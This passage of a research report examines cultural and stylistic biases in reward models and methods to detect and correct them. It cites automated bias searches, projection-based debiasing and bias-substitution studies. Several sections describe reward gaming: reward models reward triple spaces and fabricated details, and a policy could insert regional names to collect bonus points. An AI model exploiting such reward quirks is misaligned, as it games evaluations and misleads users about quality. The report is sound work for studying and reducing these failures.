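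A biased score has a large effect on what users see. If a chatbot writes one familiar and one regional story and shows the one with the higher score, users would see the regional story 34% of the time, although informed readers prefer it 55% of the time. More candidates make the problem worse. With eight stories of each kind, a regional story would win only about a quarter of the time, assuming the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

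A reward model can pick the familiar version as often as readers do and still be a poor measure of quality. If the model and the readers each pick it in 66 of 100 pairs but their choices are unrelated, they will agree on only 55% of the pairs. The model's score then has no regional bias on average but is nearly useless for choosing between two stories.

### Separating quality from bias in ordinary stories

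The stories in a benchmark are not matched, so a gap in their scores may partly reflect real differences in quality. Exam designers have a similar problem when one group of students does worse on a question, because the question may be unfair or the group may know less. They look for what *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) calls differential item functioning, in which people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly.

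For stories, the readers' ratings take the place of ability. The team fits

$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 q + \beta_2 g + \epsilon$$

where $s$ is the reward score, $q$ is the readers' average rating and $g$ is 1 for a regional story and 0 for a familiar one. The coefficient $\beta_2$ estimates the gap between regional and familiar stories that readers rate equally. If it is close to zero, the difference in quality accounts for the difference in scores.

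When the readers' ratings are noisy, this method adjusts too little for quality, a problem that matched pairs avoid. If a third of the variation in the ratings within each group is noise, about a third of any real quality difference between regions will show up in $\beta_2$ as apparent bias. Having more readers rate each story reduces the error.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests for differential functioning in language models that mark student essays. It also measures how strictly they mark in general (severity) and the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks for others. Researchers in that field usually check only whether the model's marks agree with people's. A judge could pass that check while marking one group too harshly, particularly if the group is a small part of the sample.

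### Use, restrict or replace

Before seeing the results, the team should set a limit on how much the reward model and the readers may differ in how often they choose the familiar version, for example ten percentage points. Showing that the difference is within ten points takes at least 200 pairs, and more if the observed difference is not zero.

The team can use the score if it passes for every group that matters and agrees with readers on enough individual pairs. Averaging the score over many stories requires less agreement than using it to pick the better of two.

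A score that fails the test may still be useful for a narrower purpose. It might correctly rank stories set in the same place, since a constant penalty on that place would lower all their scores equally, but the team would need to test this separately. If the purpose requires comparing stories set in different places, as NoveltyBench's does, the team should replace the score. Human readers could judge the regional stories, or another reward model might pass the test on the same pairs. The team could also retrain the model with a wider group of raters, but would then need to test it on new pairs.

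The published results should list each group separately. The 100 stories in the example might break down as follows, with each country's stories read by people who know that country.

| Setting of the regional version | Pairs | Reward model picks the familiar version | Readers pick the familiar version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 40 | 30 (75%) | 17 (43%) |
| Kyrgyzstan | 30 | 21 (70%) | 13 (43%) |
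| Peru | 30 | 15 (50%) | 15 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 66 (66%) | 45 (45%) |

The whole difference comes from two of the three countries, although the total suggests a general bias against regional stories. With 30 pairs, the Peruvian result is uncertain by about 25 percentage points in either direction, so it doesn't prove fairness. A benchmark should also publish its ranking of chatbots for each group of prompts. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the winner leads in every group or only on the stories that the reward model scores well.

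### Automated bias search

A test built by hand can only find the biases its designers think of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (February 2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy instead use language models to propose candidate biases. Their search covers one topic at a time and has four steps.

1. Six open language models write responses to prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores them. Another language model reads groups of responses with their scores and proposes features that might explain the high ones, such as "ends with a friendly phrase". It is not told that the aim is to find biases.
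2. A rewriter edits responses to add each feature while changing as little else as possible. The average change in reward measures how much the reward model likes the feature.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the same pairs. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers responses that have it and Claude prefers those that do not.
4. A language model writes variations on the most promising features, and the search repeats steps 2 and 3 with them. Features that survive five rounds go through a stricter check with three different rewriters.

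The researchers ran the search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models. The search produced 17 candidates in seven of 20 topics. In a final test on new prompts, ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude.

One of the 17 candidates was putting three spaces between words. The search began with the false hypothesis that typos raise the score, then moved through repeated words and extra spacing to triple spaces. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding specific false details also raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, although Claude preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

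None of the 17 candidates was cultural, but this is weak evidence that the model has no cultural bias. None of the 20 topics was about culture, and the one on creative writing produced no candidates. The instructions also discouraged features that would require major rewriting, which would include moving a story to another country. The search can also only find features that appear in some of the sampled responses. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model, the search often missed those involving features that were rare in the samples. If the six models seldom set a story in Burkina Faso, the search would be unlikely to find that setting.

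Using Claude as the standard is another limitation. If Claude had the same bias toward familiar settings as the reward model, the two would agree and the search would discard that candidate bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping a candidate only if the reward model's choice conflicts with a human one. It also requires that adding the feature and removing it have opposite effects. To look for regional bias, one could run either search on stories from many countries and have readers from those countries supply the human choices.

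### Which biases resist correction

Once a test has found a bias, developers may want to remove it without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models, four of them recent. Before producing a score, a reward model represents a text as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers average these lists over examples that have a feature, such as hedging, and over examples that lack it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$, and the correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

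$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

| Bias | Before correction | Result of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them | Smaller gap, with little loss of accuracy |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt | Smaller in all five models |
| Position | Scores depended on where an option appeared in a list | Clearly smaller in three models |
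| Agreement with the user | Models backed a user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases | Reducing false agreement also reduced useful agreement or had other costs |
| Style of particular language models | Weak correlation with scores, about 0.1 on average but up to 0.4 | No simple global correction, according to the paper |

The last two biases are hard to correct because they are mixed up with things the reward model should measure. A user who suggests an answer is often right, so a direction that represents agreement also contains useful information. Style is tied to content, and the relationship varies by prompt. Fein and colleagues did not test cultural biases, but a penalty on unfamiliar settings would probably be hard to correct for the same reason. A story's setting affects its names, plot and vocabulary, and a reward model may also have learned that stories about some places tend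 to be poorly written.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) selects corrections for each dataset, since different datasets need different ones. It changes only the reward model's last layer, which turns $h$ into a score. The method learns a separate correction for each of seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For a new dataset, it measures how strongly the scores vary with each feature and how much each correction would change the scores. It then applies the highest-ranked corrections, up to a set number, without using data on which responses people preferred.

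The table shows average accuracy for five reward models on three tests of style bias. The fixed correction is the one that worked best on the data used to develop the method.

| Test | Original | Fixed correction | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 42.9% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 68.0% | 73.9% |

Choosing corrections for each dataset helped on all three tests. The 18-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict calls for some caution because people preferred the shorter response in every pair, so a correction that went too far and rewarded brevity would also raise accuracy. Even after correction, the reward models were only about as accurate as guessing. In a separate experiment, two chatbots were less wordy when trained with a corrected reward model than when trained with the original. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality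 of one chatbot's answers higher with the corrected model and the other's about the same, which suggests that the correction did more than favor short answers.

None of the seven features in BiasReducer or the five style features in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) is cultural. Region could be added to BiasReducer as an eighth feature, but this would be risky because the method ranks a feature highly for correction when scores depend on it, whether or not that dependence is justified. If the stories from some regions in a dataset were really worse, the method might still remove the difference in scores. Deciding whether the correction was appropriate would require matched pairs and informed readers.

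### Why subtracting the average gap fails

Adding a constant could not correct the scores for African American English, because the gap changed direction from task to task. A constant can also fail for regional stories, even if the gap never changes direction. Suppose readers in the 100-story example find the two versions equally good on average, so the 0.8 gap is entirely bias, and the team adds 0.8 to every regional story.

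Suppose also that half the pairs are folk tales with an average gap of −1.6 and half are crime stories with an average gap of zero. The overall average is still −0.8. The gaps within each genre have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so the overall standard deviation is still 2.0.

| | Folk tales | Crime stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, original scores | −1.6 | 0 |
| Best-of-two picks the regional version | 19% | 50% |
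| Average gap after adding 0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Best-of-two picks the regional version | 33% | 67% |

After the correction, the overall gap is zero and best-of-two picks the regional version exactly half the time, so a check on the totals would show no problem. But regional folk tales still score too low, regional crime stories now score too high, and the average error per genre is still 0.8 points.

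Correcting each genre separately needs far more data. With ten genres and ten pairs in each, the estimate for a genre would be uncertain by about 1.3 points in either direction, more than the penalty it is supposed to remove. The genres might also be the wrong categories. Wang and colleagues found that their Skywork model strongly favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts, and few people would have known in advance to separate those requests.

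There is evidence of this failure with length, which is much easier to measure than culture. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied a published length correction to five reward models. Pooled across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newer models now favoured shorter responses. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before the correction.

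Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for every extra token. The heaviest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed slightly more confidence in its answers, likely in part because hedging takes extra words. Similarly, extra points for regional settings might teach a chatbot to mention Ouagadougou in the first sentence without changing the rest of the story.

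They therefore recommend testing a corrected reward model on the outputs it selects or the outputs of models it helps train, using at least two language models and measuring features besides the corrected one. For regional stories, the team would run best-of-N with the corrected scores and give the selected stories to the same informed readers. If the readers find more regional stories but judge them worse, the correction is too strong.
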